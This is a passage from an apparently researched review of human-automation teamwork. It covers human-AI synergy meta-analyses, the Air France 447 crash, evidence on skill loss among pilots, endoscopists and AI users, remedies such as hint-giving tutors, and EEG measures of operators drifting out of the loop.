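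Other researchers work on the human role directly. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues surveyed recommendations for keeping people engaged while they supervise automated driving and sorted them into six areas. These recommendations give designers something to try, but their existence is not evidence that any of them work.

Gudela Grote gives the fullest reply in *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She quotes Hancock's warning of the "apparently inexorable extinction of any human contribution" but concludes that developers need ergonomists more than ever. Ergonomists can help decide which tasks to automate and which to support, and can check whether the people accountable for a system can control it. Grote holds that control requires transparency and predictability as well as influence, a view close to that of Klein and colleagues.

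Grote gives medical AI that keeps learning from new data as an example of a hard choice. Freezing it between updates would let doctors and regulators know what system they were dealing with. But in acute care, a system that learns continuously might make a better decision and save a life. Ergonomists could help weigh the risks of each option. Unlike Hancock, Grote treats how fast a machine changes as something for people to decide case by case.

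She also concedes that her field has had little effect on AI so far, and she thinks it must itself work faster and be bolder about giving advice before the evidence is complete. She thinks attempts to halt AI development are bound to fail. Her disagreement with Hancock is therefore mostly about whether anyone will listen. Experiments on operators can't settle that, because it depends on what companies and regulators choose to do.

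### Do people and AI do better together?

Whether or not these forecasts come true, researchers can measure how well people and AI systems work together now. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

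They asked whether combining people with AI produces augmentation, meaning that the combination beats people alone, and whether it produces synergy, meaning that it beats both people alone and the AI alone. Suppose Marta correctly predicts 70 of 100 water shortages, the software predicts 85, and the two together predict 80. The software has augmented Marta, but there is no synergy, because the company would have done better using the software alone.

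Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). Here *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, also note that, in these results, combinations showed performance losses in decision-making tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. They also showed losses where the AI alone was better than people, and gains where it was not. One likely reason is that a person who is less accurate than the AI will often be wrong when overruling it.

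Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That does not follow, because the loss is measured against the AI working alone. If improved software correctly predicts 95 shortages and raises the joint score to 88, the gap between the two grows from five to seven, but the town still gets eight more correct predictions than before.

A follow-up by the same research group, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), has far more data and includes newer, generative AI.

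| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | *AutoAnalysis*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The larger loss in 2026 does not show that teamwork is getting worse, because its range of uncertainty, from −0.52 to −0.18, includes the earlier figure. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* can be used to assess synergy, since most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

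The results behind these averages vary widely. In *AutoAnalysis*, more than 90 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so a manager cannot use the average to predict what will happen in her own control room. Requiring a test of the AI alone also excludes tasks that nobody would hand over entirely to a machine.

The results are also only indirect evidence about teammates. Much such research gives a person the AI's suggestion, perhaps with a confidence level or an explanation, and lets the person decide. Few of these systems would meet Klein and colleagues' requirements, so the lack of synergy may reflect poor teamwork as much as a limit on what teams can do. Comparing a human-AI pair with the person or the AI alone also does not test Hancock's argument, because a test would have to vary how fast the AI works.

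### Is "teammate" the right word?

Calling a machine a teammate may overstate its role if it often improves a person's performance without working as a partner. Wilson and colleagues similarly criticize the phrase "human in the loop". In robot control, information flows from sensors to a controller and commands flow back, so a person can be part of an actual loop. An AI system that decides on people's applications usually has no such return path, and the phrase doesn't specify what the person can see or change. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", for language that makes such a system sound safer than it is.

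The phrase can have legal effects. European data protection law gives people certain rights only when a decision rests solely on automated processing, so adding a person with little influence may remove those rights. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call a similar mistake "the MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers try to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person.

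Wilson and colleagues mention only in passing that "collaboration" risks making machines sound human, and they do not criticise the word "teammate". But one can ask their question about that word too, namely what the machine does to justify it. Unlike Marta's software, a human teammate can be asked to explain a mistake and can suffer for it. An opinion article in Undark (2026) calls for everything an AI agent does to be traceable to the person who authorised it, so that it is always clear who could have prevented the act and who must answer for it.

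People who defend the word "teammate" mean something narrower by it. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues set designers the goal of making machines work less like tools and more like teammates, and make interdependence central to that goal. In *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, Cila (2022) uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity to ask whether an agent shows commitment, responds to its partner and gives support. This leads her to practical matters such as how an agent should offer or ask for help. The National Academies require an AI teammate to take on "responsibilities", but by this they mean assigned duties, not liability when something goes wrong.

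On this narrower meaning, a machine can be a teammate without being responsible for anything. Klein and colleagues' comparison with a young child illustrates this, though they used it to make a different point. A child can help cook dinner without being blamed for a fire, but only because an adult is in charge. Software can likewise count as a team member as long as someone else is accountable for it and has enough control to make that fair. Grote warns that this condition is often not met in practice, because accountability tends to shift to individual users, such as the people inside a self-driving car, who may understand the system least.

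The word "teammate" is therefore useful to someone deciding what a machine should show its operator, but risky in a contract or an accident report. No one knows how much harm it does. In the drone study that Cooke described, some participants blamed themselves when a supposed AI teammate misunderstood them, but they may have done so because they thought highly of AI, not because it was called a teammate.

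## Skill loss among pilots, doctors and AI users, from 2009

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that people responsible for a machine's work would be out of practice if they ever had to do that work without it. Critics of automation often cite a 2009 air crash as proof. Researchers have since measured what pilots, doctors and AI users can still do unaided. Their results support her prediction much better for some skills than for others, and the crash is an imperfect example of it.

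### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. When the airspeed readings no longer matched, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode with weaker protection against stalling.

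A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but one of AF447's co-pilots raised it. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011), the A330 climbed to 38,000 feet, the stall warning at one point sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the aircraft fell at 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea little more than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

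The official report on the Air France 447 crash is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French bureau that investigates air accidents. Its list of causes, quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), includes "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", so poor manual flying was one of the causes. But according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012), the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. This suggests that they had never learned the skill, rather than lost it. Automation still contributed to the gap, because the autopilot normally flies the aircraft at that height and pilots get no practice there in their ordinary work.

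The co-pilots also never understood that the aircraft was in a stall, according to the chief investigator, Alain Bouillard (DW, *Pilot error, sensors blamed*, 2012). The Flight Safety Foundation says they may have dismissed the stall warnings as false, or taken the aircraft's shaking as a sign that it was flying too fast. If they believed it was flying too fast, they had a reason to raise the nose, and smoother handling would not have saved the aircraft while they believed that.

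Other causes had nothing to do with the pilots' skill. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that Airbus and Air France already knew about the icing and had begun modifying the probes, but not yet on this aircraft. The European regulator had recognised how serious the icing was but had not required new probes. The BEA's 41 recommendations cover equipment certification, air traffic control and rescue as well as training.

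### What pilots keep and what they lose

A test of how steadily pilots hold an aircraft would miss poor diagnosis, which may have been the weak point on Flight 447. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested both abilities in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation the pilots used, graded their flying and asked them what they were thinking about.

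The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) treat this difference as the best-established model of how automation affects skill.

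Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Pilots who keep track of what the automation is doing may therefore keep their skills, but it may also be that pilots who find navigation hard are quicker to leave it to the computer. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could show which skills were weak but not how far each had declined.

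Other researchers have found that hand-flying skills decline too. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), in *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots*, linked the quality of pilots' manual flying to how much they had recently flown by hand. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an instrument approach by hand, without computed steering guidance. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

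These results do not really contradict Casner's, because a long-haul pilot can fly less precisely than a short-haul colleague and still fly acceptably. Haslbeck and Hoermann mainly compare pilots with different amounts of practice, although their subtitle blames automation. Short-haul pilots also have autopilots, but they make many more take-offs and landings and so get more chances to fly by hand. The two groups also fly different aircraft, which could account for some of the difference.

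Regulators have responded mostly by asking for more manual flying. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when the workload is low, and to make sure they know when to use the automation instead. Europe's regulator issued similar advice the same year. In 2022, the FAA issued a circular on managing the flight path, which covers both the knowledge and the handling skills that manual flight requires.

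That addition matters if Casner is right. A pilot who switches off the autopilot in clear weather but leaves the map and steering guidance on is practising the skill that Casner found pilots keep best. To practise the weaker skills, the pilot would have to navigate without the map or diagnose a failed instrument, which is much safer in a simulator.

### Finding polyps without the software

Medicine supplied the first direct evidence of skill loss from AI among professionals at work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for studies of doctors' performance after exposure to AI and found only one. That study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), examined colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the same video and draws a box around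 anything suspicious.

Four Polish centres began using such software routinely, but doctors still did some procedures without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted procedures from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The same 19 experienced endoscopists did both sets.

| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted colonoscopies | 795 | 648 |
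| Colonoscopies that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| **Detection rate** | **28.4%** | **22.4%** |

At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in the detection rate runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be anything from slight to serious. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still only 0.69 times the earlier odds.

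The study was observational, and Margondai and colleagues report that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation or a longer trend could explain a change over three months.

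Critics also point out that two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than the one about patients, because advanced growths are rarer and a study of this size could easily miss a fall in their detection.

#### A trial in Norway

A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea differently. In it, 13 doctors did about 5,000 colonoscopies in three phases, first without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

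| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Most of the rise among the less experienced doctors came from a change in who did the colonoscopies, rather than from learning. Three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 in the last phase, so doctors with higher detection rates made up a larger share of the group's total. After the statistical model adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 1.03 times those in the first.

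For the experienced doctors, the odds were 0.93 times the starting level (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the two confidence intervals overlap. The trials also measured different things, because one counted polyps and the other counted adenomas, and some polyps are not adenomas.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other procedures when their unassisted work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. An earlier study found that endoscopists moved their eyes less over the screen when the software was running. Doctors who are used to waiting for the software to draw a box might search less thoroughly without it, then recover the habit after a while. This would be a lapse in attention rather than a lost ability,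 though patients would still be worse off in the meantime.

Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians largely ignored the software and so had no chance to become dependent on it. It did not raise their detection at all, and some doctors complained about its sounds and false markings. The trial therefore shows that having the software available need not harm skill, but it is weaker evidence about doctors who rely on it heavily. It also lasted several years, and doctors may improve or decline over that time for other reasons.

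A lasting loss of skill is possible, but the two studies are only weak evidence for it. A clearer answer would require studying many more doctors, recording how much each one relied on the software, and testing them without it, both during the period of use and months after it was removed.

### Skill loss and unformed skill

The Polish endoscopists had a skill to lose. The trainee who joins Marta's waterworks after the upgrade does not, and needs a different test. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, offers a notation that makes the difference easier to see. Here *K*₀ is what a person can do unaided at the start and *K*₁ is what they can do unaided after a period of work:

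**change in skill = *K*₁ − *K*₀**

Suppose Marta scores 80 on a test of running the pumps by hand before the upgrade and 60 two years later. Her 20-point drop is skill loss. The trainee scores 20 on arrival and 40 two years later, while a trainee at a waterworks without the software goes from 20 to 60 in the same time. The first trainee hasn't lost any skill, but he is missing 20 points that he would have gained through practice.

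A single test at the end cannot distinguish these cases, because both Marta and the trainee would score below people who worked without the software. Marta may need only a refresher, but the trainee has to learn much of the job for the first time. The same person can also be in both positions, since, as Fan notes, even an experienced professional is a beginner with an unfamiliar tool.

### Programmers learning a new library

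The 52 programmers in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) were in that position. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, but they were learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Tamkin works at the AI company Anthropic, and Shen did the research on its fellowship programme.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors and understanding the ideas behind the library, the skills a person needs to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because a programmer can easily look up the wording of a command.

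The AI group scored 17 percent lower and did not finish significantly faster. Some participants spent more than 30 percent of the available time writing questions to the chatbot. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin credit for what that group learned.

They also watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three, people stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking the chatbot to explain the code it had written, and average quiz scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent. In the other three, which included handing over the whole task, average scores ranged from 24 to 39 percent. But only 26 people had used the chatbot, so each pattern describes a handful of them. People also chose how to use the chatbot, so the higher scores may reflect better programmers asking better questions.

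The instructions probably widened the gap by telling participants to finish as fast as they could, which encourages anyone with a chatbot to take the answer and move on. An employee with time set aside to learn might use it differently. Still, people in many workplaces are rushed, and the experiment fairly represents learning a tool on the job under a deadline.

### Fractions and giving up

Larger experiments have used simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked adults to solve fraction problems. One group had a chatbot that was given the solutions in advance, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend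 on correct answers.

In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 percent of the final problems and the others solved 74 percent. But the comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and people in the AI group who could not do fractions had passed this check with the chatbot's help. The researchers excluded hardly anyone from the AI group, compared with about a quarter of the others.

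The second experiment fixed this with a short test before the chatbot appeared. Among the 585 people in the analysis, the AI group solved 71 percent of the final problems and the others solved 77 percent. The gap had shrunk from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The difference in how many problems people skipped (10 percent against 7) was not significant. A third experiment, with reading comprehension, found differences in both scores and skipping. The evidence that AI lowers later scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up.

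How people used the chatbot also seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers.

| Group in the second experiment | Final problems solved unaided |
|---|---|
| Had no chatbot | 77% |
| Had it, used it mainly for answers | 65% |
| Had it, used it mainly for hints | 76% |
| Had it, did not use it | 89% |

The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people again chose whether and how to use the chatbot, so those who ignored it may have been the most determined to begin with.

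The people who wanted answers also scored 11 percentage points lower than they had on the first test. Adults do not forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so lower effort is a more likely reason than lost skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen a machine finish a task in seconds, doing it by hand feels like more work. The participants had nothing at stake, so they could easily have stopped trying. An operator facing a real emergency might not do the same.

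### Logic puzzles at a price

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid participants for correct answers in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. The 124 people in the analysis had to put six objects in order by following five rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the position of one object. A correct solution earned one point, and participants lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 points in another.

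In the last phase, the three groups were equally accurate. They differed in speed.

| Help available during the middle phase | Average time per puzzle afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 92 seconds |
| Expensive | 87 seconds |
| Cheap | 112 seconds |

People who had previously had easy access to help took about a fifth longer than those who had received none. A delay like that in a control room would increase operator lag without causing any wrong answers, so a test that recorded only accuracy would miss it.

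Nearly everyone got better at the puzzles over the session, including those who used help, so the experiment shows slower learning but no sign of skill loss. Wu and colleagues emphasise that people improved more when they spent a larger share of their time thinking before asking for help, while the number of requests made no difference. That comparison was not randomised, and the estimated effect is only just distinguishable from zero. The evidence for the difference in learning speed is stronger, because prices were assigned at random.

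### Minutes later and weeks later

Shen and Tamkin, Liu and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all tested people in the same session, soon after taking the AI away, so none of them measured a lasting decline. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

A score taken straight after practice can be a poor guide to what people retain. Psychologists have found that harder practice often produces worse results that day but better results later. If that applies here, a test in the same session might understate the value of struggling without AI. It might equally exaggerate the harm of using AI, if people do worse only because they are annoyed to lose the chatbot and recover by the next morning.

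Fan reviews two experiments that tested people after a delay. André Barcaui (2025) had 120 people study with or without a chatbot and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants access to an AI assistant, tested everyone under supervision, and tested them again after a week.

| Experiment | Unaided test | Result with AI, compared with no AI |
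|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Same session | 17% lower score |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Same session | 6 percentage points lower |
| Wu and colleagues, cheap help | Same session | Same accuracy, slower |
| Barcaui | 45 days later | 11 percentage points lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Soon after, and a week later | 0.27 standard deviations higher, mostly lasting the week |

Of these studies, only Barcaui's found a lasting shortfall, which suggests weaker learning because the participants were studying new material. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite of what critics would expect. Within their AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain ideas gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. Nearly every experiment shows the same pattern, but none randomly assigned how much of the thinking each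 person handed over.

Field data cover longer periods but cannot isolate the cause. Fan describes a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their scores on later supervised tests fell while their scores on unsupervised tests rose, as one would expect if many were using ChatGPT on the unsupervised tests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer groups of competitive programmers practise in a different style from older groups. The difference is consistent with AI use, but the paper's tests do not establish that AI caused it.

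No one has yet run an experiment in which some skilled operators use an AI system for a year, others work without it, and all are then tested without it. The studies of pilots and endoscopists remain the closest evidence for the kind of skill loss Bainbridge described.

### Calculators, satnavs and trainees

Similar worries about earlier tools have often been wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite two analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators improved at arithmetic and problem solving. They also cite a 2025 analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment.

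The calculator studies are the more useful comparison because many of them were experiments. They show that a machine can take over part of a skill without weakening the whole, but the pupils also had ordinary lessons in which a teacher made them learn the methods. The older of the two analyses, by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986), found an exception in fourth grade, when American children are about nine and still learning basic arithmetic. Sustained calculator use in that grade seemed to hold back average pupils. AI may pose the same risk to people who start using it before they have learned the skill.

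The study of older adults is weaker evidence. People whose memory is failing tend to give up on new devices, so good cognition may lead people to use technology as much as using technology protects cognition. A smaller study followed people over three years and found that habitual users of satellite navigation had a steeper decline in spatial memory. That supports the critics, but the study has a similar problem, since people with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use satellite navigation.

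Margondai and colleagues hypothesise that AI might differ from a calculator because a chatbot can compose a whole argument or program, while earlier tools stored information or did sums. They consider the evidence for this limited, including a much-publicised EEG study of essay writers.

In medicine, at least one study suggests that training with AI can help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the past records of six endoscopists. Those who had trained with detection software later did better in independent work than those who had trained without it. With only six doctors, the difference could reflect talent rather than training. But the result is plausible, because the software marks a polyp and leaves the doctor to examine it, so a trainee sees more examples. A learner has much less to do when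 a chatbot supplies a finished program.

### Remedies

If people lose skills or never form them because a machine does the work, the obvious remedy is to have them do some of it themselves. Bainbridge proposed a period of manual control in every shift, and aviation regulators now ask for something similar. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggested letting pilots fly both long-haul and short-haul routes, or move between them more often. Their results and Ebbatson's make it likely that practice would help, but both studies compared pilots who already differed in how much they flew by hand. A proper trial would assign extra practice at random and test the pilots months later.

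Researchers have tried changing the help that AI tools give. In a randomised trial that Fan reviews, Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned about a thousand secondary school students to one of two maths tutors built on the same model, or to no tutor.

| | Practice with the tutor | Exam without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor that gives answers | 48% better than no AI | 17% worse than no AI |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% better than no AI | No detectable difference |

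The hints seem to have prevented the harm, and the students did even better during practice. Several companies now offer a study mode that works similarly, but a user in a hurry can switch it off or open another chatbot.

#### Telling people how they use the AI

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) left the answers available and tried to influence whether people asked for them. Their 704 participants practised fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave the full solution only on request, and then took a test without help. Some received metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to think about their own thinking. In this study it was a short message after each problem that described how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had asked for.

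| Group | Problems on which people asked for the answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reduced points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback led people to request fewer answers and raised their test scores, while reducing points had no significant effect on either. People who received feedback were about as likely as others to ask for an answer at least once, but less likely to ask again on the next problem.

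The result is encouraging but fragile. Maier and colleagues tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. With the usual two-sided test, the improvement in scores would narrowly miss significance. The feedback brought people back to about the level of those who had no AI, but not clearly above it. The test also came straight after practice, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts.

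Access to the assistant alone did no significant harm in this experiment. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but Maier and colleagues could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.20 standard deviations in Liu's second experiment, because they planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.30. Maier's participants also asked for answers less often than Liu's. Fewer than 40 percent of the AI-only group ever requested one, perhaps because the assistant offered guidance first.

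#### Making help cost more

The two experiments that deducted points for using help had different results. The deduction did not improve test scores in Maier's study, but in Wu's puzzles, people who faced the larger deduction ended up faster than those who faced the smaller one, and about as fast as people who had no help. One possible reason is that Wu's points were worth money, although a request cost less than three cents, while Maier's were worth nothing. Another is that Maier's participants responded to the penalty by using the assistant less for everything, including the hints that might have taught them something.

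#### Letting the machine check the person

Another approach is for the person to do the work and the AI to check it. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues (2026), which Fan's review also includes, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large gain. This approach resembles the suggestion by Fitts and colleagues that machines do the monitoring. It suits only tasks where a person is fast enough to go first.

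Such remedies have come mostly from outside mainstream AI research. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words for the problem, but Chalkidis and Søgaard found similar neglect in the technical documents of the main AI developers, who decide what an assistant does by default.

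#### What practice costs

Practicing without automation may also harm people other than the learner. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found a polyp in 39.5 percent of patients with the software, compared with 31.9 percent before they used it. If the software caused the whole difference, a trainee who switches it off for one patient in five would miss polyps in about 1.5 more patients out of every hundred. A hospital could avoid some of these misses by having a colleague or the software review the video before the patient leaves. The software did not improve detection by the experienced doctors, so the same practice would have done their patients little or no harm.

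## What brain recordings show about operators, from 2017

A hospital finds out that its doctors have lost a skill only when it tests them without the software. Researchers in neuroergonomics, the study of the brain at work, want to detect problems earlier. If an operator's brain activity or eye movements showed that she had stopped following the process, the system could give her something to do before she missed anything. These researchers have found changes in recordings of pilots, air traffic controllers and students supervising machines, but it is harder to say what the changes mean or whether acting on them helps.

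### What EEG and eye trackers measure

EEG (electroencephalography) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the small voltages that large groups of brain cells produce together. A computer splits the recording into rhythms and measures the strength of each. Research on operators mostly uses three of these rhythms.

| Rhythm | Cycles per second | A common interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | About 4 to 8 | Drowsiness, when it rises |
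| Alpha | About 8 to 12 | Less attention to what the eyes see, when it rises |
| Beta | About 12 to 30 | Alertness, when it rises |

EEG can also show how the brain responds to a particular kind of event, such as a tone or a mistake. Other activity hides the response to any single event, so researchers average the responses to many events to get an event-related potential. EEG shows when something happens in the brain much better than where. Brain scanners are better at showing where than when, but they are too large to fit in a cockpit.

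An eye tracker uses infrared light to record where people look and for how long. Some trackers also record blinks and pupil width.

Brain and eye recordings run continuously and need no response from the operator, which makes them easier to use at work than other measures of situation awareness. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017), a review, explains that one of the most common tests stops the simulation, blanks the screens and asks the operator what was on them, a method that is impossible to use on a crew in flight. Reaction times are informative only if people react often, which supervisors rarely do. A missed failure shows that an operator was out of the loop, but by then the harm may have begun.

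### The first brain-driven automation

Engineers had tried to use such signals long before 2017. In 1995, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome built a system that calculated an index of engagement from a person's EEG and used it to switch a task between automatic and manual control. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, give the index as

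**engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)**

where each name stands for the strength of that rhythm. It usually lies between 2 and 20, and a higher value is supposed to mean that the person is more engaged. Three later studies, from 1999 and 2000, found that people steered better by hand when the system decided when to give them the steering.

Bailey and colleagues asked whether the benefit came from the brain signal itself. They gave 40 students a set of pilot-like tasks, one of which switched between automatic and manual. For half of the students, the engagement index controlled the switching. Each of the others got the same schedule of switches as a student in the first group, but their own EEG had no effect. If the benefit comes from switching at the right moment for that person, the students whose own EEG controlled the switching should do better.

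Bailey and colleagues found that letting a person's own EEG control the switching had no significant effect on performance, although students prone to complacency had better situation awareness with it. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But the result raises a problem for every later trial, because a person who gets some manual work during a dull shift may become more alert regardless of what triggers it.

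In another experiment, Bailey and colleagues let students press a button to turn the automation on for ten seconds. These students did worse on one of their tasks than students who got the same switches without asking, and they reported a higher workload. This conflicts with the review cited by the National Academies, in which operators generally did better when they chose the level of automation. However, having to press a button every ten seconds is a chore, and few real systems would work that way.

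### The out-of-the-loop brain

By 2017, researchers had measured slow takeovers for two decades without agreeing on what happens in the operator's head. Berberian, Somon and colleagues (2017) at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, proposed in *The out-of-the-loop Brain* that neuroscience could help describe, measure and compensate for the problem. Their account combines mind wandering, weaker monitoring of errors and a reduced sense of control.

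Mind wandering means thinking about something unrelated to the task. Everyone does it, between 24 and 60 percent of the time depending on the study. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how it could gradually take an operator out of the loop. An operator whose mind wanders takes in less of what's on the screen, so her understanding of the situation gets worse. The screen then makes less sense to her and holds her attention less well, and her mind wanders more.

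Several findings fit this account. The brain's early responses to sights and sounds are smaller during mind wandering. In a simulator study from 2015, Casner and Schooler interrupted pilots to ask what they were thinking about. With more automation, pilots who had no task to perform on the system thought more about unrelated matters and less about the flight ahead. The result also shows that pilots can use the attention automation frees for things other than flying. It does not show whether trust or mind wandering comes first, since a pilot may let his mind wander because he trusts the autopilot, or come to trust it because his mind was elsewhere while it worked.

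EEG recordings show that people's brains respond within a fraction of a second when they make a mistake or watch someone else make one. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* reviews studies in which people saw a computer, a virtual character or a brain-controlled device make an error. Most of these studies recorded at least one of the two brain responses that people show to another person's mistakes, with similar timing and at similar places on the scalp.

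So the brain does register a machine's errors, but the theory also requires this response to weaken when people have supervised a machine for a long time or have little say in what it does. If it does, an engineer might use the response to tell how well an operator is monitoring. But measuring an event-related potential takes many repetitions, which are hard to get from a machine that fails once in five years.

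A reduced sense of control is the feeling that one's actions no longer cause what happens. Berberian had reported in 2012 that operators can feel this under automation. It may plausibly explain why someone would stop checking results, because results that do not seem to be one's own are easy to ignore. Marta may feel this when the software sets a valve she would have set herself, but the feeling need not make her a worse operator.

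### Does a reliable machine let the mind wander?

In *A Preliminary Study on the Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering Frequency*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) worried that pilots would fill the time an autopilot saves with unrelated thoughts instead of planning the flight. An obvious explanation is complacency, in which people who trust a machine see no need to watch it. If so, their minds should wander more when the machine is reliable and less when it keeps making mistakes.

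*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) tested whether an autopilot's reliability affects how often its operators' minds wander. Sixteen people supervised an autopilot that steered around obstacles, for 45 minutes with a reliable version and 45 minutes with an unreliable one. They reported whether they were concentrating, thinking loosely about the task or thinking about something else. As intended, people trusted the unreliable version less and found the work more demanding, but their minds wandered about as often with either version.

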